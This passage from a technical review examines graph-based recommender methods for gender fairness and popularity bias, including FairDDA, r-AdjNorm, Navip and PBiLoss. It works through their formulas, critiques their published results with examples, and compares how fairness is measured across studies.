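It then turns the difference between the two models into a probability, with a maximum of 1:

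p = min(1, exp(r_debiased − r_accurate))

Suppose a man has watched four films. The accuracy-trained model gives them an average score of 0.75 for him, and the debiased model gives them 0.70.

| Film | Accuracy-trained score | Debiased score | Relative score | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Die Hard* | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.15 → −0.10 | −0.25 | 0.78 |
| *Alien* | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.05 → +0.10 | +0.05 | 1 |
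| *Amélie* | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 → +0.05 | +0.10 | 1 |
| *Notting Hill* | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.15 → −0.05 | +0.10 | 1 |

*Die Hard* is the only film whose relative score falls, so only its edge should be at risk of pruning. But Xu and colleagues define p as the probability that the edge is pruned. Under that definition, the program would always delete the edges to the other three films, and would delete the edge to *Die Hard* 78 per cent of the time. Hardly any edges would remain across the whole graph.

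The formula fits the method's hypothesis only if p is the probability of keeping the edge. The next step supports this reading, because the program multiplies the edge's entry in the adjacency matrix by a number that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and a 1 keeps the edge. The edge to *Die Hard* then stays in the graph 78 per cent of the time, and the edges to the other films always stay. The paper's introduction, however, defines sensitive edges the opposite way, as those with lower scores in the accuracy-trained model.

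Even if p is the probability of keeping an edge, the published sampling formula doesn't quite produce it. To make the random choice trainable, the program adds Gumbel noise to ln p and keeps the edge if the sum is at least zero. This happens with probability 1 − e^(−p), which is 63 per cent when p is 1 and 54 per cent when p is 0.78. If the code follows the formula, FairDDA drops more than a third of the edges it scores as harmless and is only slightly more likely to drop the suspicious edge in the example, which would be close to random dropping. The usual version of this technique uses ln(p/(1 − p)) and a different noise distribution, which gives the intended probability.

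Like FDA, the rule can also override real differences in taste. The debiased model may rank *Die Hard* lower for this man because it can no longer use the fact that men tend to like action films, even though he may have loved it. Two losses limit this damage during training. One rewards the model for ranking the original interactions correctly, and the other, a contrastive loss, aligns vectors from the original and pruned graphs.

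### Feature masking and the independence loss

FairDDA also edits the vectors. If a user's debiased and biased vectors are similar in a particular entry, the method assumes that this entry carries information about gender. A small neural network, the detector, looks at the entry-by-entry product of the two vectors and produces a mask f:

f = exp(−σ(detector(x_debiased ⊙ x_biased)))

x_augmented = x_debiased + x_debiased ⊙ f

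The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Since σ lies between 0 and 1, f lies between 0.37 and 1, so the method multiplies every entry by a factor between 1.37 and 2. Xu and colleagues call this masking, but it never removes or shrinks an entry. Sensitive entries can only lose importance relative to the others, by at most about a third.

The independence loss acts on gender information more directly. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures whether two sets of vectors depend on each other in any way, including ways that a simple correlation would miss. For m users, it is

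HSIC = trace(K_a H K_b H) / (m − 1)²

K_a is a table of how similar each pair of users is according to their augmented vectors, and K_b is the same for their biased vectors. H subtracts the averages. The result is high when pairs that are similar in one table also tend to be similar in the other.

In an example with two men and two women, suppose the biased vectors give a similarity of 1 to people of the same gender and 0 to people of different genders. If the augmented vectors group them in the same way, HSIC is 4/9, or about 0.44. If the augmented vectors instead group them by taste, with a man and a woman who like science fiction in one group and a man and a woman who like romance in the other, HSIC is 0. Lowering the loss therefore pushes the model to group users by something other than gender.

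The independence loss applies to the augmented vectors and affects the debiased vectors through the contrastive loss. In the best MovieLens setting, the weights were 30 for the independence loss, 0.1 for the contrastive loss and 1 for reconstructing the original interactions. These weights alone don't measure importance, because the losses are on different scales.

### FairDDA's results

Xu and colleagues compared FairDDA with nine other fairness methods, all on LightGCN and with gender as the sensitive attribute. The table shows some of the MovieLens-1M results for ten-item lists. DP and EO are the Jensen–Shannon versions of the list gap.

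| Method | NDCG | DP | EO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.202 | 0.292 | 0.361 |
| FDA | 0.187 | 0.264 | 0.344 |
| FairGNN | 0.196 | 0.147 | 0.261 |
| FairIB | 0.200 | 0.141 | 0.204 |
| FairMI | 0.213 | 0.134 | 0.223 |
| FairCoRe | 0.214 | 0.123 | 0.198 |
| FairDDA | 0.214 | 0.118 | 0.183 |

FairDDA reduced DP by 59 per cent and raised NDCG by 6 per cent. FDA, which generates mirrored preferences for the other group, reduced DP by only 10 per cent and lowered NDCG by 7 per cent. On LastFM-360K, FairDDA lowered DP from 0.286 to 0.102 and raised NDCG from 0.197 to 0.200, while FDA lowered DP to 0.229 and NDCG to 0.170.

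FairDDA's advantage over the strongest rivals is much smaller. Its DP was 3.4 per cent lower than FairCoRe's on MovieLens and 16 per cent lower on Last.FM. FairCoRe learns vectors for users' real attributes and for altered ones, then tries to remove what depends on the attribute. FairMI and FairIB also separate users' vectors from sensitive information, and FairIB uses HSIC to do this. All three greatly reduced the list gap by acting on vectors, so a large reduction doesn't require pruning.

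As with FDA, there are no separate NDCG figures for men and women. Overall accuracy rose, so the lists didn't become more alike simply by getting worse for everyone, but accuracy could still have risen for one group and fallen for the other.

Xu and colleagues also tested FairDDA on MovieLens users' occupations, which form 21 groups. It had the lowest DP, 0.213, compared with 0.236 for FairIB and 0.246 for FairCoRe. Plain LightGCN's DP and EO for the 21 occupations match its values for two genders to four decimal places, which is very unlikely unless somebody copied them. The reduction in DP relative to LightGCN is therefore unreliable, but the comparison between the fairness methods may still be sound.

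### How much pruning contributes

To find out which parts of FairDDA matter, Xu and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are the results for ten-item lists:

| Version | MovieLens NDCG | MovieLens DP | Last.FM NDCG | Last.FM DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.202 | 0.292 | 0.197 | 0.286 |
| FairDDA without the independence loss | 0.216 | 0.246 | 0.207 | 0.224 |
| FairDDA without feature masking | 0.207 | 0.129 | 0.200 | 0.116 |
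| FairDDA without edge pruning | 0.214 | 0.125 | 0.198 | 0.104 |
| Full FairDDA | 0.214 | 0.118 | 0.200 | 0.102 |

FairDDA still achieved 96 per cent of its reduction in DP on MovieLens and 99 per cent on Last.FM without pruning, but only 26 and 34 per cent without the independence loss. Based on the table, pruning appears to make little difference once the independence loss is in place, although Xu and colleagues conclude that it effectively mitigates bias.

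Pruning doesn't explain the higher accuracy either. On MovieLens, NDCG was the same to three decimal places with and without pruning. The version without the independence loss was the most accurate on both datasets, which suggests that the gain over LightGCN comes mainly from the contrastive training and that removing gender information reduces that gain.

Removing one part at a time measures what that part adds when all the others are present. On MovieLens, removing pruning raises DP by 0.007, removing feature masking raises it by 0.011, and removing the independence loss raises it by 0.128. These sum to 0.146, but the full method reduced DP by 0.174. The remaining 0.028 could come from parts that were present in every version, such as the contrastive loss, or from reductions that either of two parts can produce without the other.

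If pruning and the independence loss remove the same information about gender, the loss can compensate when pruning is absent. Pruning would then look unimportant even if it worked well alone.

The version of FairDDA without the independence loss still includes pruning, but it isn't a fair test of pruning. FairDDA identifies sensitive edges by comparing an accuracy-trained model with a debiased one. Without the independence loss, the second model is hardly debiased, so the pruning step has little information about which edges to remove. This version had a DP of 0.246, which means that pruning, feature masking and contrastive training together reduced DP by only 0.046.

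A better test would be to prune edges using the debiased vectors from a finished run, then train an ordinary LightGCN on the resulting graph. Training another LightGCN with the same number of edges deleted at random would show whether the choice of edges matters. This control is especially important because the published sampling formula would drop many edges almost at random, and random dropping with a contrastive loss already produced most of AdvDrop's gains on Yelp2018.

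## Reweighting edges by item popularity

AdvDrop's bias scores rose with an item's popularity, although the model was not explicitly trained to detect popularity. Other methods target popularity bias directly. They compare groups of items rather than users, usually the most popular fifth against the rest. Their explanation for the bias is either the weights in message passing or that people can only choose from what a service shows them.

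Recommendation accuracy can differ greatly between popular and less popular items. Naeimi and Chehreghani (2025), in *PBiLoss*, trained LightGCN on a small MovieLens dataset and scored its ten-item lists separately for the most popular fifth of films and for the rest. NDCG was 0.349 for the popular films and 0.045 for the others.

### How stacked layers favour popular items

Jiajia Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *How Graph Convolutions Amplify Popularity Bias for Recommendation?*, argue that message passing adds to the problem in two ways. The first is that popular items pull harder on users' vectors during training. An item with d interactions contributes d terms to the loss. It also has roughly d times as many routes to a distant user as an item with one interaction, and LightGCN's normalisation divides the weight of each route by √d. The total pull is therefore proportional to

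d × d/√d = d√d.

An item with 400 interactions would pull 1,000 times as hard as one with 4. Users' vectors move towards the popular items, which then score higher for almost everyone. The formula treats all other factors as equal across items, and the team found that those factors varied much less than d√d in a trained LightGCN.

The second claim is that each extra round of message passing widens the score gap between popular and rare items. Its proof is weaker. It requires the popular item to weight a user's vector at least as heavily as the rare item does, but LightGCN's rule does the opposite for two items linked to the same user. Jiajia Chen and colleagues support this condition with averages over groups of items, which don't establish it for any particular pair. They also analyse only the last round's vectors, whereas LightGCN averages all rounds. The argument is therefore plausible,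 but not quite a proof about LightGCN.

In their experiment on Gowalla, a dataset of location check-ins, adding layers raised recall and lowered the share of rare items in 20-item recommendation lists, which is consistent with the explanation.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested many more rounds, up to 32, in *Investigating Accuracy-Novelty Performance for Graph-based Collaborative Filtering*. One of their measures, PRU, is the correlation between an item's popularity and how high it ranks in a user's list, so 0 means the two are unrelated. On Amazon-Book, LightGCN's PRU rose from 0.184 with two rounds to 0.202 with four, 0.253 with eight and 0.419 with 32.

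Most of that growth happens at depths that hardly anyone uses. Between two and four rounds, the average popularity of recommended items fell slightly on the other two datasets. Not all graph models amplify the bias. On Yelp2018, PRU was 0.213 for matrix factorisation, 0.249 for LightGCN and 0.099 for GCMC.

Jiajia Chen and colleagues also propose a remedy, DAP, which corrects the vectors of a frozen model instead of its edges. After each round, it clusters similar nodes, then subtracts from each node's vector an estimate of what the more popular and less popular nodes in its cluster contributed. On Yelp2018, DAP raised LightGCN's NDCG@20 from 0.0516 to 0.0521 overall and from 0.0046 to 0.0073 for rare items.

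### Changing the exponents

Zhao and colleagues change the edge weights themselves. Their method, r-AdjNorm, replaces the two square roots in LightGCN's normalisation with adjustable powers:

weight = 1 / (degree of the receiving node^r × degree of the sending node^(1−r))

Setting r to 0.5 gives LightGCN's usual weight. Suppose a user with 25 interactions has chosen one item with 4 interactions and another with 400, and that every other user of these items also has 25.

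| Quantity | r = 0.5, degree 4 | r = 0.5, degree 400 | r = 1, degree 4 | r = 1, degree 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item's weight in the user's vector | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| User's weight in the item's vector | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Total weight of all users in the item's vector | 0.4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Surprisingly, raising r increases the popular item's influence on the user relative to the rare item's, as the first row shows. The correction comes from the effect in the last row. At r = 0.5, the popular item collects ten times as much total weight as the rare one, so its vector tends to be longer, and longer vectors produce larger dot products. At r = 1, every item's vector is an average of its users' vectors, so extra users no longer add length.

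Zhao and colleagues derive the same pattern for infinitely many rounds, on a graph where each node also sends messages to itself. An item's score is then proportional to (degree + 1)^(1−r). The popular item in the example would score 80 times as high as the rare one at r = 0, about nine times as high at r = 0.5, and equally high at r = 1. These ratios greatly exaggerate the effect of three rounds, because in the limit every user gets the same ranking. But in the experiments, too, r = 0 was the most biased towards popular items and r = 1 the least.

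For the main comparison, the team tuned r until the lists were about as novel as those of matrix factorisation. The table compares ordinary LightGCN with this tuned version on 20-item lists. The third column converts the published novelty score into the geometric mean number of training interactions per recommended item.

| Dataset | NDCG | Typical popularity | PRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-Movie | 0.0323 → 0.0327 | 95 → 73 | 0.185 → 0.135 |
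| Amazon-Book | 0.0225 → 0.0228 | 89 → 67 | 0.212 → 0.153 |
| Yelp2018 | 0.0426 → 0.0416 | 122 → 100 | 0.249 → 0.188 |

PRU fell by about a quarter and accuracy hardly changed, which is a good result for a method that requires no extra computation. But the recommended items are still much more popular than the average item on Amazon-Movie, which has only about 16 training interactions. Zhao and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for rare items, so it isn't clear how many of the rarer recommendations were good.

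The paper also tests edge dropping based on item degree, which had a much smaller effect, lowering PRU only to 0.173 on Amazon-Movie. The comparison may be unfair to dropping, because the paper makes the drop probability inversely proportional to an item's degree. Taken literally, that would mostly remove edges to rare items.

### Dividing by the chance of exposure

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Neighbor Aggregation for Graph Neural Network in Recommender Systems*, start from what users were shown. If a service puts a song in front of everybody, a click on it reveals little about the person who clicked. A click on a song that the service rarely shows is more informative. Their method, Navip, therefore divides each edge by the estimated chance that the interaction would occur under the service's existing policy:

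chance = √(item's degree / highest degree of any item)

If the most popular item has 1,600 interactions, the chance is 0.5 for an item with 400 and 0.05 for an item with 4. Dividing 1 by these chances gives weights of 2 and 20. Navip then rescales the weights so that those entering each node add up to 1.

The ratio between the two items is 10 to 1, as in LightGCN, because Navip's estimate grows with the square root of the degree and LightGCN divides by that same square root. For messages into items, Navip's weights reduce to a plain average over users, as in r-AdjNorm with r = 1. Kim and colleagues compare Navip with plain averaging in both directions, not with LightGCN's usual normalisation, so their results don't show whether exposure weighting improves on the standard model.

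The table gives results for ten-item lists, first with plain averaging and then with Navip. The Alexa dataset contains a week of requests to Amazon's voice assistant, and the Yahoo dataset contains song ratings. The hit rate is the share of tests in which the one correct item made the list when ranked against 99 randomly chosen others.

| Dataset | NDCG, frozen model | NDCG, retrained | Hit rate, most popular tenth | Hit rate, least popular tenth |
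|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 0.222 → 0.247 | 0.222 → 0.224 | 0.369 → 0.373 | 0.361 → 0.363 |
| Yahoo | 0.124 → 0.127 | 0.124 → 0.126 | 0.638 → 0.631 | 0.071 → 0.076 |
| MovieLens | 0.283 → 0.283 | 0.283 → 0.286 | 0.812 → 0.811 | 0.142 → 0.149 |

The large gain on Alexa nearly disappeared when the model also trained with the new weights. Kim and colleagues suggest that the starting vectors adapt to whatever weights the model uses, which seems right. Testing a reweighting scheme only on a frozen model may therefore overstate its benefit.

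Rare items gained a little on all three datasets, but they remained far behind popular ones on Yahoo and MovieLens. Kim and colleagues also built the Alexa and MovieLens test sets by sampling rare items more often, which favoured Navip.

### Using similarity as a sign of popularity

A formula based on degree treats all edges to an item alike. *Heterophily-Aware Fair Recommendation using Graph Convolutional Networks* (Gholinejad and Chehreghani, 2024) introduced HetroFair, which gives each edge its own correction. It divides LightGCN's weight by λσ(eᵤ · eᵢ), where λ sets the overall strength. The reasoning is that popular items have large dot products with most users' vectors, so dividing by a function of the dot product should weaken those items' edges.

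For the same user and the same two items, with λ = 1, if the dot product is 0 for the rare item and 3 for the popular one, the sigmoid gives 0.5 and 0.95. The rare item's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the popular item's from 0.01 to 0.0105, so the rare item now counts 19 times as much as the popular one instead of 10 times.

However, the model also uses a large dot product to represent a good match, so HetroFair weakens even the edge between a user and an obscure film they love.

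The second part of the method concerns heterophily, the tendency of unlike nodes to link. Gholinejad and Chehreghani connected items that appeared in the same user's history and checked how often connected items shared a category. The rate was 70 per cent for Amazon's films but at most 11 per cent in four other Amazon datasets. (Low rates are partly inevitable there, since the electronics dataset alone has 528 categories.) They took this as a reason to weight each entry of a message separately:

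wᵤᵢ = λσ((eᵤ · eᵢ)W)

W is a vector of learned weights, one for each entry of the message, and the method divides each entry by its weight.

The formula does not require W to be positive. Where an entry of W is −1, a dot product of 3 multiplies the message by about 21, while a dot product of 0 doubles it. That entry would favour popular items more than before. Gholinejad and Chehreghani still report that HetroFair was more accurate and fairer to rare items than competing methods across six datasets, and that both parts contributed.

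A newer method, DPAA, also relies on similarity. In *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering*, Islam, Faruk and colleagues (2026) calculate an edge's weight from 1 minus the cosine similarity of its two vectors, which ignores the vectors' length. They point out that vectors are unreliable early in training, so weights based on them can spread errors through the graph. DPAA therefore starts with vectors from an already trained model and gradually shifts to the ones it is learning.

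DPAA also gives more weight to later rounds of message passing, because these reach a wider range of items. This is in tension with Zhao and colleagues' finding that more rounds increase popularity bias, although DPAA can weaken the edges to popular items first. Islam and colleagues report better results for both popular and niche items.

### Popularity that reflects quality

Some items are popular because they are good. If one film has a hundred times the audience of another, part of the difference may come from advertising and earlier recommendations, and part from people telling their friends to see it. Neither an item's degree nor an exposure estimate calculated from it separates these causes.

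Some evidence suggests that removing part of popularity's influence gives better accuracy than removing all of it. As Jiajia Chen and colleagues strengthened DAP's correction, overall accuracy rose and then fell on all three of their datasets. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern as they increased r. But both teams used test sets with the same mix of popular and rare items as the training data. Users can't click on items the service never showed them, so recommending popular items scores well on these tests partly because those items were more visible. AdvDrop's results on Yelp2018 showed how much accuracy can depend on this mix.

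Kim and colleagues' test on the Yahoo data can't show whether people liked the rarer songs, because they counted every rating as a positive, even the lowest. The data should be suitable for answering that question, since 5,400 users rated songs chosen at random.

Gholinejad and Chehreghani (2025), in *Disentangling Popularity and Quality*, try to help only those rare items that deserve it. They first delete the edges of rare items that seem poor, then train LightGCN on what remains. To judge an item, they compare each of its ratings with an expected rating:

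expected rating = user's average + item's average − overall average

A rating above this threshold counts as positive. If an item has fewer than 20 interactions and less than two-thirds of its ratings are positive, the program deletes all its edges. Because the rule depends only on the item, this includes edges from users who gave it the highest rating. The item then sends no messages and never appears as the preferred item in training.

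The expected rating creates a serious problem because it already includes the item's average. Suppose the overall average is 3.8, and three people with average ratings of 3.4, 4.0 and 4.2 each rate three items.

| Item | Ratings | Expected ratings | Positive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5 | 4.6, 5.2, 5.4 | 1 of 3 | Deleted |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 1.6, 2.2, 2.4 | 1 of 3 | Deleted |
| C | 5, 5, 1 | 3.3, 3.9, 4.1 | 2 of 3 | Kept |

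The rule measures how ratings spread around an item's average rather than how high they are, so it treats an item everybody loves the same as one everybody dislikes, and keeps one that divides opinion. When ratings spread evenly, about half of them are positive, so many rare items would fail regardless of quality. If the code follows the published formulas, the filter is probably closer to deleting rare items than bad ones. Comparing each rating with only the user's average would avoid this.

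After filtering, the method replaces the BPR loss with an edge classification loss. BPR trains the model to rank recorded interactions above unrecorded ones, whereas edge classification trains it to predict separately whether each user–item pair should have an edge. The method multiplies the loss by 1 − λ for recorded pairs and by 1 + λ for unrecorded ones. Gholinejad and Chehreghani intend this weighting to increase the penalty for overlooking a relevant rare item. But the loss on unrecorded pairs penalises high scores, and about 80 per cent of the items in those pairs are rare, so the extra weight seems to work against that aim.

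The table shows 20-item results for ordinary LightGCN, then LightGCN on the filtered graph, then the full method. PRI is like PRU, but compares items' popularity with their average rank across users.

| Dataset | NDCG | PRI |
|---|---|---|
| Bookcrossing | 0.062 → 0.075 → 0.075 | 0.315 → 0.409 → 0.051 |
| Amazon Electronics | 0.044 → 0.048 → 0.048 | 0.341 → 0.427 → 0.160 |
| Amazon CDs | 0.117 → 0.134 → 0.121 | 0.149 → 0.184 → 0.001 |
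| Amazon Health | 0.118 → 0.127 → 0.125 | 0.410 → 0.445 → 0.243 |
| Amazon Toys | 0.068 → 0.088 → 0.087 | 0.209 → 0.131 → 0.039 |

Deleting edges raised accuracy on all five datasets but worsened PRI on four of them. The fairness gains came mainly from the new loss. On Bookcrossing, edge classification without the extra weights lowered PRI to 0.113, and adding the weights lowered it further to 0.051.

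Filtering may have improved accuracy by making the test easier. On Amazon Toys, filtering alone raised recall for 300-item lists from 0.603 to 0.812. That dataset has only 871 items with an average of 21 interactions each, so the filter could have removed much of the catalogue. If it also removed those items from the test set, the test became easier. A cutoff of one-half deletes fewer edges, and with it the full method scored 0.110 on Amazon CDs, below ordinary LightGCN, which is consistent with this explanation.

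### Changing the loss and keeping the graph

PBiLoss leaves every edge and weight in place. Naeimi and Chehreghani add a second ranking loss to BPR, with a small weight w:

Loss = BPR loss + w × popularity loss

The popularity loss has the same form as BPR, but always pushes a less popular item above a more popular one. One version, PopPos, draws both items from the user's own history. If a woman has watched *Alien* and an obscure documentary, it pushes the documentary above *Alien*, though nothing in the data shows that she prefers it. The other version, PopNeg, pushes the documentary above a popular film that she hasn't watched. Ordinary BPR training might have drawn the same pair, so PopNeg makes a weaker assumption. The method decides which items are popular either with a fixed cutoff or by random sampling, where an item with more interactions is more likely to be drawn as the popular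 one and less likely to be drawn as the less popular one.

PopNeg with a fixed cutoff, which labels about a fifth of items as popular, worked best overall. These are its results with LightGCN on ten-item lists:

| Dataset | NDCG | PRU | PRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epinions | 0.0666 → 0.0671 | 0.542 → 0.522 | 0.533 → 0.512 |
| iFashion | 0.0391 → 0.0401 | 0.509 → 0.490 | 0.575 → 0.563 |
| MovieLens | 0.3075 → 0.3164 | 0.568 → 0.548 | 0.816 → 0.804 |

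Accuracy rose slightly on all three datasets, but PRU fell by only about 4 per cent and PRI by 1 to 4 per cent. The edge-classification method reduced PRI far more, but it was tested on different datasets and used a filter that may have changed the test. PBiLoss doesn't have that ambiguity, and it doesn't delete any user's interaction history.

Naeimi and Chehreghani also tested r-AdjNorm, which did surprisingly badly, raising PRI from 0.533 to 0.554 on Epinions and from 0.575 to 0.631 on iFashion. One possible cause is a mistake in the formula for item vectors, which their paper prints with the two exponents swapped. With the swapped exponents, setting r to 1 in the earlier example would give the popular item 100 times the total weight of the rare one, instead of the same weight. If their code contains the same mistake, raising r above 0.5 would have strengthened the bias it was supposed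 to reduce.

*PBiLoss* treats a correlation of 0 as ideal, while *Disentangling Popularity and Quality* treats −1 as ideal, which would mean ranking the least popular relevant items first. If people like popular items somewhat more, both targets are too low.

### Effects on gaps between users

Helping rare items could help users with unusual tastes, but whether it narrows the gap between men and women depends on who has those tastes. The experiments with r-AdjNorm, Navip, edge classification and PBiLoss compare results by item popularity, not by gender or age. Naeimi and Chehreghani leave fairness between groups of users to future work. Navip's results could be compared by gender, since Kim and colleagues tested it on the MovieLens dataset with 943 users, which records their gender.

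In the 2022 reproduction by Boratto and colleagues, women's NDCG on MovieLens-1M was 71 per cent of men's when everyone received the most popular films, compared with 79 per cent for UserKNN's personalised lists. On Last.FM-1K, recommending the most popular artists favoured women, the better-served group there. These results suggest that moving away from popular items might narrow the gap on both datasets, but possibly only by making the better-served group's lists worse.

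Edge deletion carries the opposite risk. Gholinejad and Chehreghani acknowledge that their filter may remove items that appeal to a small, distinct group, whose members would then see fewer of the things they like. A film with 15 viewers, all older women, could lose every edge, and the graph would then hold less evidence of those women's shared taste. An easy first test of whether reweighting avoids this would be to run r-AdjNorm on MovieLens-1M at several exponents and report NDCG separately for men and women.

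## Whether the reported trade-offs can be compared

Separate NDCG scores for men and women would make r-AdjNorm comparable with edge addition, but not with FDA or FairDDA, which measure fairness by the gap between the lists recommended to each group. The same recommender can be fair by the gap in NDCG and unfair by the gap in lists, or the reverse.

### Equal quality and equal lists

Suppose a film service has equal numbers of women and men. One version recommends the same ten action films to every man and the same ten dramas to every woman, and NDCG is 0.4 for both groups. Another version recommends the ten most popular films to everyone, and these suit men better.

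| Version | Men's NDCG | Women's NDCG | Utility gap | List gap (DP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action for men, drama for women | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 1, the maximum |
| The same popular films for everyone | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Something close to the second version appears in real data. Malitesta, Marras and colleagues (2024), in *How Fair is Your Diffusion Recommender Model?*, compared eleven recommenders with two simple references, random lists and the most popular items. On MovieLens-1M, recommending the most popular films produced the largest gender gap in NDCG of all thirteen, although everyone's list was nearly the same. (The lists differ a little if the system leaves out films that a user has already seen.)

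Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Fairness Benchmark in Recommendation*, found no consensus on what fairness to users means. They sorted existing definitions into equal quality and independence from the sensitive attribute. For independence, they used a third kind of measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between two groups' distributions of predicted scores. If the test pools scores over all films, it can miss the first version's segregated lists completely, because men's high scores for action and women's high scores for drama could form identical distributions.

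### What each method can claim

The methods differ in what they change and in how their developers measured the result.

| Method | What it tries to change | Main fairness result |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Amount of data from each group | Utility gap |
| FairDrop | Share of same-group edges | Gap in predicted links between people |
| GNNUERS, edge addition | Utility gap | Utility gap |
| FDA | Preferences in the training data | List gap |
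| FairDDA | Dependence of user vectors on gender | List gap |
| *FairDgcl* | A classifier's ability to predict gender | Utility gap |
| AdvDrop | Differences between vectors from two versions of the graph | Difference in predicted scores |
| r-AdjNorm, Navip | Weight of popular items' edges | Popularity of recommended items, or accuracy for rare ones |

GNNUERS and edge addition directly optimise a smooth version of the measure that their developers report, which gives them an advantage in any comparison of utility gaps. When edge addition works, it is evidence that a particular frozen model serves both groups about equally well, but not that men and women see the same films. One of its policies adds edges only to the items that the worse-served group most prefers, which could make the two groups' lists differ more.

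FDA and FairDDA can be said to make lists more alike. Whether that is fairer depends on users' preferences. Xu and colleagues recognise this by defining unfairness as systematically different recommendations for groups with similar preferences. But DP would penalise the action and drama lists even if every user had asked for exactly those films.

### Changing only the model

A fairness method should achieve more than a developer could by choosing a different recommender. In *Auditing Consumer- and Producer-Fairness in Graph Collaborative Filtering*, Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues (2023) tested eight graph models without any fairness method: NGCF, LightGCN, DGCF, LR-GCCF, UltraGCN, GFCF, and versions of GCN and GAT adapted for recommendation. They tried 48 combinations of settings and reported detailed results for one sample of Amazon data, Amazon Men.

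On the user side, the audit split users into quarters by number of interactions and measured how much NDCG varied between the quarters. On the item side, it measured the share of less popular ("long-tail") items in the recommendation lists, how evenly recommendations were spread over the catalogue, and how novel they were. It did not measure differences by gender or age.

In a preliminary comparison on three Amazon datasets, graph models were more accurate than two older methods but recommended fewer long-tail items, and neither kind was consistently fairer to users. Among the graph models, GAT recommended more long-tail items but was less accurate, DGCF was more accurate but recommended fewer of them, and LR-GCCF had the best balance of the two. GFCF was accurate, and its performance was fairly even across the four quarters of users. For UltraGCN and DGCF, fairness to users depended heavily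 on the settings. If a fairness method also retunes its backbone, the improvement attributed to the method could therefore come from the retuning.

Anelli and colleagues interpret a negative correlation between NDCG and their user-side measure as a trade-off. But lower values of that measure are fairer, so unless they reversed the scale first, the correlation means that the more accurate models were also fairer to users.

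They also compared models by the number of message-passing rounds. Each figure below is the best result from any graph model with that number of rounds, and higher is better in all three columns.

| Rounds | NDCG | Evenness across the catalogue | Long-tail share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.409 | 34.2% |
| 2 | 0.088 | 0.438 | 34.3% |
| 3 | 0.085 | 0.493 | 34.4% |
| 4 | 0.084 | 0.509 | 38.2% |

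Wider neighbourhoods were associated with slightly lower accuracy and a more even spread of recommendations. Zhao and colleagues found that many rounds strengthen popularity bias, but most of the increase came beyond four rounds, so the two results may not conflict. The Amazon data also average fewer than two interactions per item, so a model may need distant neighbours to learn anything about a rare item.

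The table has two weaknesses. First, the best scores in different rows come from different models, and the best NDCG for one round comes from GFCF, which uses a shortcut formula instead of passing messages round by round. Second, Anelli and colleagues picked the best settings separately for each measure. DGCF had the best user-side score at every distance, a near-perfect 0.0002, but that score may come from a version of DGCF with poor accuracy.

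### How far the gender gap moves

The comparison by Malitesta and colleagues covers gender. The table shows some of their results for 20-item lists, with NDCG and the utility gap multiplied by 100. MultiVAE, DiffRec and L-DiffRec are generative models that reconstruct a user's interactions from a compressed or noisy version of them.

| Model | MovieLens NDCG | Gap | Long-tail share | Tokyo NDCG | Gap | Long-tail share |
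|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.14 | 0.19 | 79.8% | 0.22 | 0.01 | 80.0% |
| Most popular | 10.42 | 2.54 | 0% | 5.57 | 0.85 | 0% |
| LightGCN | 13.09 | 1.43 | 8.1% | 9.87 | 0.47 | 7.4% |
| XSimGCL | 12.80 | 1.34 | 10.5% | 11.37 | 0.23 | 11.1% |
| NeuMF | 12.67 | 1.54 | 11.8% | 10.93 | 0.09 | 10.2% |
| MultiVAE | 12.04 | 2.43 | 2.6% | 9.21 | 0.59 | 3.7% |
| DiffRec | 13.19 | 2.03 | 6.2% | 11.53 | 0.22 | 10.8% |
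| L-DiffRec | 12.85 | 2.25 | 10.8% | 10.77 | 0.02 | 17.0% |

On MovieLens, switching from DiffRec to LightGCN narrows the gender gap by 30 per cent and lowers NDCG by less than 1 per cent. If men are the better-served group, women's score rises by about 3 per cent and men's falls by about 2 per cent. Resampling narrowed the MovieLens gender gap by 14 to 23 per cent and FairGap narrowed it by 9 to 16 per cent, so neither is clearly better than changing the model. Edge addition is clearly better, as it cut LightGCN's gap from 1.70 to 0.06.

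The fairest model on one dataset may not be the fairest on another. L-DiffRec had the second-largest gap of the eleven recommenders on MovieLens but the smallest in Tokyo. LightGCN had the third-smallest gap on MovieLens but the second-largest in Tokyo.

The random lists show a problem with the measure itself. Their gap is only 0.19, but it implies that men scored about 19 per cent higher than women, compared with 12 per cent for LightGCN. This difference arises because men's longer histories leave more hidden films to hit, not because of taste. With recall, which divides by the number of hidden films, the random gap almost disappears (0.01 on an average of 0.61). UltraGCN's gap is 1.37 points in NDCG but only 0.06 in recall, so whether it needs a fairness method depends on which score one uses.

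Results for the same model also vary widely between studies. These are four published gender gaps for an unmodified LightGCN on MovieLens, all in NDCG:

| Study | NDCG | Gap | Gap as a share of NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* | 0.060 | 0.0019 | 3% |
| Malitesta and colleagues | 0.131 | 0.0143 | 11% |
| Boratto and colleagues, 2024 | 0.125 | 0.0170 | 14% |
| *FairDgcl* | 0.195 | 0.0315 | 16% |

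Before any edges are edited, the largest gap is more than 16 times the smallest. *FairDgcl*'s method nearly halved its starting gap, but the remaining gap of 0.0176 is larger than the one Boratto and colleagues started with. Ranking methods from different papers by the remaining gap would therefore be wrong. Comparing percentage reductions is somewhat better, although they can exaggerate changes to small gaps.

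### Users and providers

Film studios, sellers and musicians also have a stake in recommendations because they need people to see their work. Helping them could conflict with fairness to users if it means replacing good recommendations with obscure ones.

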